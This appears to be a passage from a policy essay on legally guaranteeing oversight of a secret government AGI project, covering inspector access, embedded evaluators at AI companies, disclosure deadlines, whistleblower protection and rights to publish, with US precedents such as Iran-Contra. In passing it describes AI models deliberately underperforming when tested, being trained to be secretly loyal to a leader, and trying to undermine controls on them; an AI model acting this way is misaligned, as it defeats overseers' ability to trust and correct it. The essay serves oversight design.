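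Access is harder to secure at secret sites. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board keeps staff at the weapons plants it oversees, but in 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order that narrowed the board's access to facilities and personnel. Congress responded in 2019 by writing "prompt and unfettered access" into the board's statute. The department may still withhold information from anyone who lacks a clearance or, in its view, a need to know, so the department under review makes the final decision about each person.

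A statute for an AGI board should close this gap. The government could investigate members' backgrounds before appointing them, and the appointment itself would then give them access to every compartment in the project. After that, only a panel of judges could suspend a member's access, based on evidence about that member. A spy on the board might steal the model weights before the judges ruled, but the government could address most of that risk by letting members read the material only on terminals at the site that do not allow copying. If the danger was immediate, it could suspend the member for a few days while the judges considered the case, provided that an alternate with the same access took over at once. A President might still argue, with some support from *Egan*, that the arrangement is unconstitutional. But he would have to do so openly and against a specific provision, which is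 harder than leaving a clearance application undecided.

### The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The nearest thing to a resident inspector in AI is the embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving these evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. He cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered that "we will do the same".

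Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six evaluators have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague. Anthropic's other evaluators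 have much less access.

OpenAI's arrangements, announced a month later, are short and narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's team will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will first examine a single large training run, and Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was a main purpose of Amodei's original proposal.

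The limits on assessors' access to employees and their messages may matter as much as the limits on scope. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to others, that the industry has no standards yet for such work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property, although it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

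No statute requires either company to let evaluators in or keep them. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that the companies also choose the reviewers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's commitment voluntary and wants the law to require embedded evaluators. Until then, a company that ended the arrangement would mainly risk damage to its reputation. It could also weaken the arrangement without ending it, because evaluators rely on knowledgeable insiders. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety employees. According to Boise State Public Radio, one of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for two outside groups that had investigated a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in July.

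None of this access would automatically continue after classification. Under the 2009 executive order, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a private company's weights normally fall outside the classification system. A centralized project would bring them inside it. Anthropic could then not lawfully show classified weights to METR's team unless the government had cleared the team, whatever Anthropic's agreement with METR provided. Each evaluator would need a clearance, which is normally open only to US citizens, and access to the project's compartment. The citizenship rule could exclude much of Apollo's staff, since Apollo began in London. The government might well clear some of these people because it would need their skills, but it could choose the ones it found convenient.

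To solve this, a law of the kind Amodei proposes would have to cover a government project as well as companies, and specify who clears the evaluators. Congress could also pay now to clear a reserve of experienced evaluators, while their work is still unclassified. Clearance would not give them a right to enter the project, but officials could no longer say that vetting them would take a year.

### What an inspector of AI has to see

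Most access rights cover documents and people. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* says that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board may see agencies' records, including classified ones, and can take a refusal to the head of the agency. The article recommends that any overseer of national security AI also have an explicit right to underlying data, training and testing processes, and the models themselves. The recommendation is sound, because a lawyer could otherwise argue that model weights are not "documents".

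Access to the weights lets inspectors run their own tests, including on checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Comparing checkpoints can show when a dangerous ability or behaviour appeared. Inspectors also need a version without the filters that block harmful answers, or their tests will measure the filters rather than the model. The training data matters because it includes the instructions and rewards that shaped the model's behaviour. If a leader had ordered staff to make the model secretly loyal to him, as Davidson and colleagues fear, the training data might contain evidence of this even if ordinary tests did not reveal it.

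Logs record what people asked the model to do and what it did, including work that automated agents performed when nobody was watching. Inspectors should receive the logs directly from the computers that generate them, in a form the project cannot edit. They should receive staff messages the same way, because engineers often discuss a problem long before it appears in a report.

Compute records show how much work each chip did and for whom, and they are the best protection against an undeclared training run. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in thirty days. If the chips were busy throughout and the project's declared work accounts for 50 million of those hours, inspectors know that the other 22 million went to undeclared work. They can check the total against metered electricity use, which is difficult to hide. These checks would not reveal what the undeclared work was,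 and they would miss a second site completely, so the inspectors' right of access has to cover every facility that the project uses or rents.

An oversight body needs enough staff to read all this material. Just Security reports that the privacy board had 25 staff at the end of 2023, and it identified only one of them as a technologist. If a body of that size had the right to inspect training data, it could do little except hand the inspection back to the project.

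### Why briefings are not enough

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project's technical teams present a safety case to her board before each major step. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. It is sensible to put this burden on the teams, but it lets the people who want to proceed select the evidence. Even an honest team could mislead the board. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model may recognise when it is being tested and deliberately underperform. A team could then report the results accurately without knowing that they were misleading, and a board that had only the report could not discover the mistake.

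Anthropic's first experiments with outside review show that a careful reviewer needs more than the finished document. When METR reviewed the company's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it also received an unredacted internal critique of the report, unredacted sample data from earlier tests and the evidence behind a previous decision about a model's capabilities. METR still had to ask Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions on which its judgement would depend. The confirmations were useful, but METR had to rely on the company's word. An inspector inside a secret project should be able to check the most important assumptions herself, which requires computing power that the project does not ration. If she has to borrow the project's chips, she will have to wait until it can spare them, and it is unlikely to spare any in the week before a major training run.

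## Writing events that force disclosure

An inspector with full access to an AGI project still can't read every log, and engineers may know about a problem weeks before she finds it. A disclosure trigger makes the project responsible for reporting. It is an event defined in law that obliges someone to report to a named recipient by a deadline. Whoever drafts the law has to choose the event, who decides whether it has happened, the deadline, the recipient, and what happens if no report arrives.

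The outcome of most real disputes has depended on who decides whether the event that forces disclosure has happened. An official with that power can avoid the deadline without defying the law, by reading it narrowly and saying that the event hasn't happened. Outsiders can hardly dispute his reading if the facts are secret.

### Dates, compute and capabilities

Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever effective compute rises by a set amount or a model shows a capability on a list drawn up in advance. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, so a new method that gets twice as much out of each operation doubles it.

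The date trigger leaves nothing to decide, because nobody on the project can dispute that a quarter has ended, but a report may come three months late. The capability trigger is the most relevant to danger, but it is the easiest to avoid because the team that runs the tests also judges the results. Hastings-Woodhouse found that AI companies' own lists were often vague about which scores would count. She wants the project to set its reporting thresholds well below the level at which work would have to stop. This is a good idea partly because the project could then file a report without conceding that a model was dangerous.

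The size of the compute step affects how many reports a training run triggers, and when. The company frameworks that Hastings-Woodhouse cites set it at a doubling (OpenAI), a fourfold rise (Anthropic) and a sixfold rise (Google DeepMind). Suppose the project's last report covered a model trained with effective compute C, and the next run will use 10C at a steady rate over 100 days. The doubling rule triggers reports at 2C, 4C and 8C, on days 20, 40 and 80. The fourfold rule triggers only one, at 4C on day 40, because its next threshold is 16C. The sixfold rule also triggers one, at 6C on day 60. This assumes that the law counts compute as the run uses it. If the law counted only finished models, each rule would produce a single report after the run was over.

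The adjustment for algorithms also gives the project some discretion over what it reports. Suppose the 10C run uses five times as many operations as the last one, and better algorithms have doubled the value of each operation. A team that estimated the improvement at 10% instead of 100% would report 5.5C, which crosses two of the doubling thresholds but misses the sixfold threshold. This could happen without dishonesty, because researchers can reasonably disagree about such estimates. A drafter should therefore add a trigger based on raw operations, which inspectors can check against the chip records, and require a report at whichever threshold the run reaches first.

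Hastings-Woodhouse would send these reports to the project's leadership, its auditors and its risk monitoring team. For sudden dangers, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to get urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. According to a 1979 description, any official could write a CRITIC message, and the National Security Agency (NSA) sent it to every recipient at once. The AGI version should also deliver messages simultaneously, so that no manager can hold one up on its way to the top. It should add the inspectorate in Congress as a recipient, and it should not need the NSA's permission to transmit.

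### Covert action and the "timely fashion" clause

U.S. law already specifies in detail when the President must disclose covert action, which means activity to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the President must approve each action in a written "finding" and report it to the two congressional intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight legislators: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces this option to a 1980 law. He may also give no advance notice if he informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains why he waited. The President decides whether the circumstances are extraordinary,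 and the statute does not define "timely".

On 17 January 1986 President Reagan signed a finding that authorized arms sales to Iran and directed CIA head William Casey to "refrain from reporting" it to Congress (Los Angeles Times, 1987). A Lebanese magazine exposed the dealings in early November, and Casey briefed congressional committees on 21 November, ten months after the finding. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Angry After Iran Briefing*, he insisted that Reagan had never been obliged to tell them. The Justice Department supported Reagan in an opinion, *The President's Compliance with the “Timely Notification” Requirement of Section 501(b)*, which argued that reporting duties in foreign affairs must be read consistently with the President's constitutional authority. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that William Barr, who held senior posts in the department,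 provisionally supported the view that this authority gave the President "virtually unfettered discretion".

Reagan had a real reason for secrecy, because a leak might have endangered the American hostages in Lebanon whom the government was trying to free. But that danger would last as long as the operation did. If "timely" meant the President could wait until disclosure was safe, the clause set no deadline.

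The CIA helped with an arms shipment in November 1985, before Reagan signed the finding, and argued that later approval was enough. Senate staff replied, in a report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Casey Misled Panel on Iran, Report Claims*, that this would let the agency present the President with "a fait accompli, too late to be undone". A trigger that depends on a signature can fail if officials start work without one. For an AGI project, the trigger should be a physical event, such as the chips starting a run, rather than a form approving it.

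Congress fixed part of the law. In 1988 the Senate passed a bill to limit any delay to 48 hours, but it did not become law. A 1991 statute barred retroactive findings and gave the President at most 48 hours to put an urgent decision in writing, but kept the words "timely fashion". In 2010 Congress added a better safeguard. When the President limits a finding to the eight leaders, he must tell the other committee members that it exists and describe it generally. Every 180 days he must either let all of them read it or restate in writing why he can't. An AGI statute should copy this, because legislators can ask questions about a secret once they know it exists. However, the safeguard applies only when the President has told the eight leaders, so it would not have helped in 1986.

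Telling a few leaders also achieves little if they cannot judge what they hear. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not consult staff or lawyers and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" what he had heard. The programme continued. At least one recipient of every report on an AGI project therefore needs technical staff with security clearance.

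The covert-action statute would probably not reach an AGI project. Training a model is not an attempt to influence conditions abroad, and the statute excludes traditional military activities, which Congress has defined since 2018 to include secret military operations in cyberspace. If an intelligence agency took part, the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* would require it to keep the committees "fully and currently informed", the same phrase that worked well for atomic energy. But this duty applies only as far as it is consistent with protecting "exceptionally sensitive matters", and officials could put almost anything in an AGI project under that heading.

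### Two complaints from intelligence staff

Congress has also created a trigger that employees can set off themselves. Someone who works in intelligence can report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general of the intelligence community, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the Director of National Intelligence has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. In 2019, the acting director withheld a complaint past that deadline even though the inspector general had found it credible.

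On 12 August 2019 the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, received a complaint that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to help his re-election campaign. Atkinson found it credible and sent it to the acting Director on 26 August. The acting Director's seven days to forward it ran out on 2 September. His office had consulted the Office of Legal Counsel, a part of the Justice Department whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. On 3 September the Office of Legal Counsel answered that the acting Director had no duty to forward the complaint.

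The Office of Legal Counsel's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), an unclassified version of that answer, concludes that the seven-day deadline did not apply because the complaint did not meet the law's definition of an urgent concern. The definition covered problems in "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the Director's authority. Atkinson argued that the complaint qualified because the Director helps to protect elections from foreign interference. The lawyers replied that the President's diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity and that the President did not belong to the intelligence community. They referred the allegation to the Justice Department's own Criminal Division.

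That reading of the text was defensible, but it let lawyers who worked for the President make the final decision on whether Congress would see a complaint about him. CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general, protested that the opinion had "effectively overruled" Atkinson, but the Office of Legal Counsel (2019) stood by it in October. By then Congress had the complaint. The deadline had not forced the White House to release it, but Atkinson's short notice to the committees on 9 September did. The notice disclosed that the complaint existed but none of the secret details, and the White House gave way under public pressure later that month.

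In 2022 Congress gave the inspector general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. The activity also no longer has to be under the Director's authority. This is the right fix, but it makes the inspector general's job security more important. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020, years before the mass dismissals of January 2025. The Office of Legal Counsel had also noted constitutional doubts about requiring subordinate officials to give Congress classified information, and it could raise those doubts again. The statute bars courts from reviewing what the Director or the inspector general does under this procedure.

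The next well-known case showed that one step had no deadline. On 21 May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint alleging that someone had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an agency's legal office had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. According to Associated Press' *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (2026), the allegation about restricted access concerned Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. Congressional leaders began reading the complaint on 2 February 2026, 257 days after the employee filed it.

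Associated Press' *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (2026) reports that the employee's lawyer accuses Gabbard of withholding the complaint, while her office denies any delay. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026) describes the best evidence, a timeline from Christopher Fox, a former Gabbard aide who became inspector general in October 2025. The complaint was held up for months while Fox's office sought clearance for the Director's lawyers to read it. A 43-day government shutdown and changes in leadership added to the delay, and Gabbard's new general counsel could not read the complaint until 1 December. On 4 December Fox raised the matter with Gabbard, who said nobody had told her that her approval was pending. The White House Counsel was then to review the complaint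 for a possible claim of executive privilege, and Gabbard's approval came on 30 January.

The complaint may have been weak, and this record does not prove that Gabbard buried it. Fox's predecessor, Tamara Johnson, found the allegation about the restricted report not credible and could not assess the one about the legal office. Fox wrote that he would probably not have called the matter urgent. But Johnson had decided that the allegations would be urgent if true, which gave the employee a legal right to take them to Congress. As Director, Gabbard controlled the last step even though the complaint accused her. The employee first needed her instructions on how to contact Congress securely, and the law set no deadline for giving them.

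An AGI statute could fix this by letting the employee hand the complaint to cleared staff at the inspectorate in Congress if the instructions did not arrive within three days. An official named in a complaint should have no say in how it is sent. The statute should also keep an existing rule that lets complainants tell committee members that a complaint exists and when they filed it. A 2024 amendment, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, is riskier because it starts the 14 days only when the employee confirms that they intend to go to Congress. Anyone who is slow to ask for that confirmation can delay the deadline.

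### Incident deadlines for AI companies

Two states have written disclosure triggers specifically for AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Choice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes injury | A similar list of incidents |
| Who decides | The company | The company |
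| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Silence | A civil penalty of up to $1 million | A civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

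New York's deadline is much shorter, but the two periods start slightly differently. A company that spent three weeks determining whether an incident had occurred could report to New York 72 hours later and claim to be on time. A better rule would start the period when any employee first has good reason to suspect an incident, and let the company correct its report later.

The list of events in California's law also leaves gaps. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AGI project should have to report the theft of its weights even if nobody has been hurt, because the report may be useless by the time somebody is. Large developers must also send California summaries of their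 assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. That provision is closer to what an AGI project needs, since its most capable models might never be released.

OpenAI's Medicare incident in 2026 shows how long a report can take even when nobody claims secrecy. The incident, which involved Australia's public health insurance scheme, reportedly took place on 18 June, was discovered in August and was disclosed to the Australian authorities on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. At least 44 of those days passed before anyone discovered the incident, and at least ten more passed between discovery and the report. A deadline that runs from discovery would have applied only to the second delay. To shorten the first, the law has to require monitoring and set a maximum time for reviewing the logs. A classified project would have the same difficulty noticing its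 own incidents, and could then add a security review before telling anyone.

Neither state law would reliably bind a federal project. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court explained that a state cannot directly regulate a federally owned facility doing federal work, even if a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly allows this. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A company might still have to report on its separate commercial models. But its staff could not send classified details to California or New York officials without federal permission, so Congress would have to create a federal duty to report to recipients with the necessary clearance.

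### Dissent channels and whistleblowers

The triggers so far depend mainly on people in charge, but a dissent channel starts with the staff. Hastings-Woodhouse models her proposed channel mainly on the Differing Professional Opinions process at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Employees there who disagree with a technical decision can put their case to a three-person panel, whose members ideally know the subject and work outside the employee's chain of command. They can appeal the result. They can also stay anonymous by using a surrogate, which is useful because employees fear retaliation and some have suffered it. The process is meant to resolve the disagreement, whereas other agencies have channels that only ensure that leaders hear a dissenting view.

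A surrogate would offer less protection in a small compartment. If only four people worked on a test, their manager could probably guess who had objected to it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing the panel from the project's internal auditors, but they may answer to the same leaders as the engineer. At least one panel member and all the surrogates should come from the inspectorate in Congress. Opening a case should itself trigger disclosure, with a copy going to the inspectorate the same day. The filing date is a plain fact, so disclosure wouldn't have to wait for a manager to agree that the engineer's concern was valid.

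Such an engineer's legal protection depends heavily on who employs her. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most federal civil servants, excludes the main intelligence agencies. It also lets the President exclude other agencies or units that work mainly on foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and he could try to apply that exception to an AGI project. Intelligence staff have a separate law against reprisals, but it leaves enforcement to the President. Even for civil servants the Whistleblower Protection Act covers, Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Office of Special Counsel, the government's whistleblower office, regards protection for using a dissent channel as "untested".

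Contractors would probably do much of the work, and their protection has different gaps. A 2013 law protects contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but it excludes work connected with intelligence agencies. The wording also fits a physical defect such as a cracked pipe better than a model that might deceive its developers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. This would be a considerable improvement, because an engineer can often show that a risk is plausible long before she can show that it is specific.

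Forethought wants protection for people who speak to Congress. An AGI statute should provide it by naming the project, covering both civil servants and contractors, and listing the people in Congress who may receive classified reports. It should also protect employees' security clearances. Otherwise, a manager who cannot dismiss an engineer for complaining could bar her from the building by taking away her clearance, and after *Egan* she might struggle to challenge that in court.

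### A certificate that has to arrive

All these triggers share a weakness. If no report arrives, it could mean either that nothing has happened or that someone has decided not to send one. A drafter can remove much of this ambiguity by requiring a certificate at fixed intervals, even when there is nothing to report.

Suppose a certificate is due at noon every second Monday. The project's director, the head of its testing team and the person in charge of its compute records each sign it. It lists every training run above a set size, each threshold crossed, any access refused to an inspector, any new dissent case and any exception an official has invoked. Copies go separately to the inspectorate in Congress, to the senior member of each party on both intelligence committees, to the panel of judges and to the executive board. If a copy is missing at noon, its intended recipient must tell all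 the others that day, and an inspector goes to the site. A missing certificate counts as a reportable event, so nobody in the project has to agree that one has occurred.

U.S. law already requires something similar of the intelligence inspector general, who must certify twice a year whether the office has had full and direct access to the information it needs. An inspector general who has exhausted every alternative and still cannot obtain an important document must notify the committees immediately. An AGI inspectorate should make the same declaration alongside the project's own, so that recipients can compare the two.

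No exception should excuse the project from sending the certificate. In a genuine emergency, it could leave out the details and send one line stating that a reportable event had occurred and that a fuller account would follow by a given date. A spy would learn very little from that line. A President could still order the staff to stop sending certificates, perhaps on constitutional grounds, but several people outside the executive would know within hours that he had done so. Illness or a power cut would cause some false alarms, so deputies should be able to sign, and an unnecessary site visit would do little harm.

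False certificates are a bigger risk. If a fortnightly rule had applied in 1986, Casey would have had to sign about 22 false certificates between the Iran finding and his briefing, or leave a gap. The Senate staff report concluded that he misled a committee about the arms sales even after they were public, so he might well have signed. The certificate therefore needs signatures from several people who keep different records, and each should be personally liable for a false statement. The head of testing might not know about an undeclared run, but whoever keeps the compute records probably would. That person could refuse to sign without revealing anything classified. The recipients would then know that something was wrong, but they would need a legal right to warn the public.

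## Giving members a right to publish

In the United States, an overseer with a clearance usually has to ask the executive before telling the public anything about a secret programme. Anyone who joins a highly sensitive compartment signs an agreement to submit future writing about it for pre-publication review, in which officials remove whatever they consider classified. The Supreme Court enforced such an agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not argue that the book contained secrets, but the Court still made him surrender his earnings from it.

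Officials can also stall a review without refusing anything. In April 2020 the official reviewing a book by John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, concluded that it no longer contained classified information. The White House then started a second review under a political appointee and never sent Bolton a letter of approval. He published in June anyway. The Justice Department sued him and dropped the case a year later.

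An overseer who publishes real secrets risks prison. Under the Espionage Act, anyone who wilfully gives national defence information to people not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison for each offence, and the Act's text contains no public-interest defence. Membership of an oversight board would not change this. If the existence of an AGI project were secret, a member might break the law just by saying that its guards had turned her away. Members therefore need a publication right, a power to release findings without the executive's consent, and Congress has to enact it before they have to use it.

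### Who has to act to stop a report

Publication rules differ mainly in what it takes to keep a report secret.

| Rule | What keeps a report secret | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Release needs consent | The executive refuses, or says nothing | The report stays secret |
| Release unless an official objects | An official objects | The report comes out |
| Release unless the head of government objects in person | The head of government signs an objection | The report comes out |
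| Release by the body alone | The body decides against release | The report stays secret until the body decides |

Each rule makes it harder for the executive to stop a report than the rule above it. The biggest increase is from the first rule to the second, because under a consent rule an official can block a report by doing nothing.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, needs the Prime Minister's consent to publish a report. It must remove anything the Prime Minister considers harmful to the intelligence agencies' work, and the law sets no deadline for an answer. On 17 October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian activity in Britain, including possible interference in elections. The committee expected an answer within two weeks, but the government said such reports usually took longer. Parliament dissolved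 in early November with the report still secret, and Johnson cleared it only after winning the December election.

By then the committee had no members, because its membership had lapsed when Parliament dissolved. The Prime Minister nominates new members, and the committee did not form again until July 2020. It published the report on 21 July, 278 days after sending it to Johnson. He never formally refused publication, and each delay had an ordinary explanation, but voters could not read the report before the election.

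The US privacy board works under a similar rule. It must publish its reports to the extent that protecting classified information allows, and Just Security notes that a board member criticized it for not seeking declassification of a report on XKeyscore, an NSA surveillance programme. Just Security recommends that an overseer of national security AI have a duty to ask for declassification. This would help a little, but officials often refuse. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senator's Challenge to War Powers Secrecy Blocked*, people with authorized access formally challenged 954 classification decisions in fiscal year 2016 and won at least a partial change in 167. The next year they did so in 58 of 721. When Senator Chris Murphy tried to challenge the secrecy of a report on the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, he ran into a dispute over whether he counted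 as an authorized holder of the information. An AGI statute should say that board members count as authorized holders.

Australia comes closer to the second rule. Its Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, who reviews counterterrorism and security laws, puts sensitive material in a separate classified version of a report. The minister must then present the unclassified version to each house of Parliament within 15 sitting days of receiving it. Officials can press the monitor to move a passage into the classified version, but the minister can't lawfully hold back the rest. An AGI statute should set the deadline in calendar days, because 15 sitting days take three months, on average, in a parliament that sits 60 days a year, and a long recess or an election can extend that.

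### The Kennedy assassination records

In 1992 Congress ordered the release of government records on the assassination of President Kennedy and created a five-member Assassination Records Review Board to decide what could stay secret longer. When the board ordered an executive agency to release a record, only the President could overrule it, and he could not delegate that decision. To protect even a minor secret, such as a name, an agency had to persuade the President to take up the matter himself and explain his decision in writing. Agencies appealed some of the orders to President Clinton, but he overturned none. The board voted on more than 27,000 records before it closed in 1998.

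The same Act required the release of all remaining material by 26 October 2017, unless the President certified that an identifiable harm outweighed the public interest. On the day of the deadline, President Trump gave the agencies another six months. In April 2018 he let them withhold some material until 2021, and President Biden then postponed the deadline more than once. After Trump ordered the release, the National Archives published tens of thousands of pages in March 2025, more than seven years late.

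The President himself had to decide on both the board's orders and the 2017 deadline, but this requirement restrained the agencies only while the board existed. In 2017 one signature covered thousands of records, and nobody with the board's authority remained to argue for releasing each one. An AGI statute should therefore require a separate objection to each report, and the oversight body has to outlast the deadlines it enforces.

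### Congress's power to publish over an objection

The intelligence committees of Congress have the third kind of rule, and the full chambers have the fourth. Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate committee in 1976, and clause 11(g) of House Rule X set out nearly the same procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes both as still in force. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest and notifies the President. It may publish after five days unless the President objects in writing, in which case the full chamber can vote to publish anyway. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) explains that this procedure authorizes publication without declassifying the information, which only the executive can do.

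In the Senate, a disputed release could take about two weeks. Once the dispute reaches the full Senate, senators must meet in closed session on the fourth day, finish by the ninth, and then vote in public without debate, according to Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014). But nobody has to refer the dispute to the full Senate, and referrals have no deadline. A senator who wanted to publish three redacted pages of a committee report complained in a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2006) that the process would probably run past the end of the session.

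Neither chamber appears to have ever used this procedure to override a President. Point of Order found in 2014 that the full Senate had apparently never voted under section 8. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) lists no use in the Senate and one in the House, in 2018. On 29 January that year, the House committee voted to release a memo by its Republican chairman, Devin Nunes, about the FBI's use of surveillance powers during the 2016 election campaign. Trump declassified the memo on 2 February, so the full House did not have to vote.

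The committee invoked the rule again on 5 February for a memo by its Democratic members. This time the White House counsel, Don McGahn, replied that the President would treat the vote as a request for declassification and could not grant it yet. Point of Order's *The HPSCI Russia Report, Reconsidered* argues that this letter had no effect under the rule, which requires the President to object personally and certify the threat to the national interest. That is the better reading, so the committee could have published the memo when the five days ran out. It accepted redactions instead, and the memo appeared on 24 February.

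The power has mattered mostly as a threat. In 2014 the Senate committee wanted to publish a summary of its report on the CIA's interrogation programme, but asked the White House to declassify it rather than invoking section 8. The White House demanded redactions. The Intercept (2014) reports that these included the pseudonyms that let readers follow the same person through the report. Senator Wyden told Yahoo News that he would use "whatever tools it takes", including the resolution (Common Dreams (2014)). The summary came out that December after months of bargaining. The House committee also relied on declassification this year. It voted on 24 March to release its transcripts of Atkinson's 2019 testimony, and published them in April after the Director of National Intelligence's office reviewed them (House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford Releases Transcripts from 2019 Hearings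 with Former ICIG Michael Atkinson* (2026)).

Some of this reluctance comes from the procedure itself. A CIA assessment of Resolution 400 described section 8 as about as favourable to the executive as could be hoped for. But legislators have also been too willing to treat secrecy as final. Members of the Senate committee often said that classification had stopped them from warning the public about the NSA's collection of telephone records. The Anchorage Daily News (2013) pointed out that section 8 had always allowed them to try.

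Committees were bolder before these rules existed. In November 1975, Senator Frank Church's committee was ready to publish its report on CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders. In his *Letter to Senate Leaders Concerning the Report of the Senate Select Committee*, Ford (1975) repeated his objection that publication was not in the national interest. The Senate discussed the report in closed session without voting on its release, and the committee published it the same day. The committee still had to bargain over other material. The National Security Archive (2025) describes a CIA proposal to let it publish its case history on Chile if four others stayed secret.

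A committee that publishes on its own can also lose its access to secrets. In September 1975 a House committee under Otis Pike released material that the Ford administration thought had exposed American eavesdropping. The White House stopped sending the committee classified documents until the two sides reached an agreement. A President would find it harder to punish an AGI inspectorate by cutting off its access if it received logs directly from the project's computers.

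For full reports on an AGI project, the best rule would be the one Congress already has, with its gaps closed. An objection should be valid only if the President signs it within five days. The objection should then go automatically to the full chamber, and the report should be published if the chamber has not voted within ten more days. The President could still keep the report secret, but only with the support of a majority of legislators.

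### What the Speech or Debate Clause protects

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause gives individual legislators a protection that other overseers lack. For speech or debate in either house, they "shall not be questioned in any other Place". On 29 June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used a subcommittee hearing to put the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, into the public record. No other senator was there to object, according to Just Security's *The White House Latest Move to Undermine Congressional Authority*.

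In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that nobody outside the Senate could prosecute Gravel or question him about what happened at the hearing. It gave the same protection to an aide for work that would have been protected if Gravel had done it himself. The ruling was narrower than Just Security's account suggests, because the Court also held that the Clause did not cover Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher, Beacon Press, to print the papers. A legislator can therefore read a secret aloud on the floor or put it in a hearing record, but the Clause would not protect her for giving it to a newspaper.

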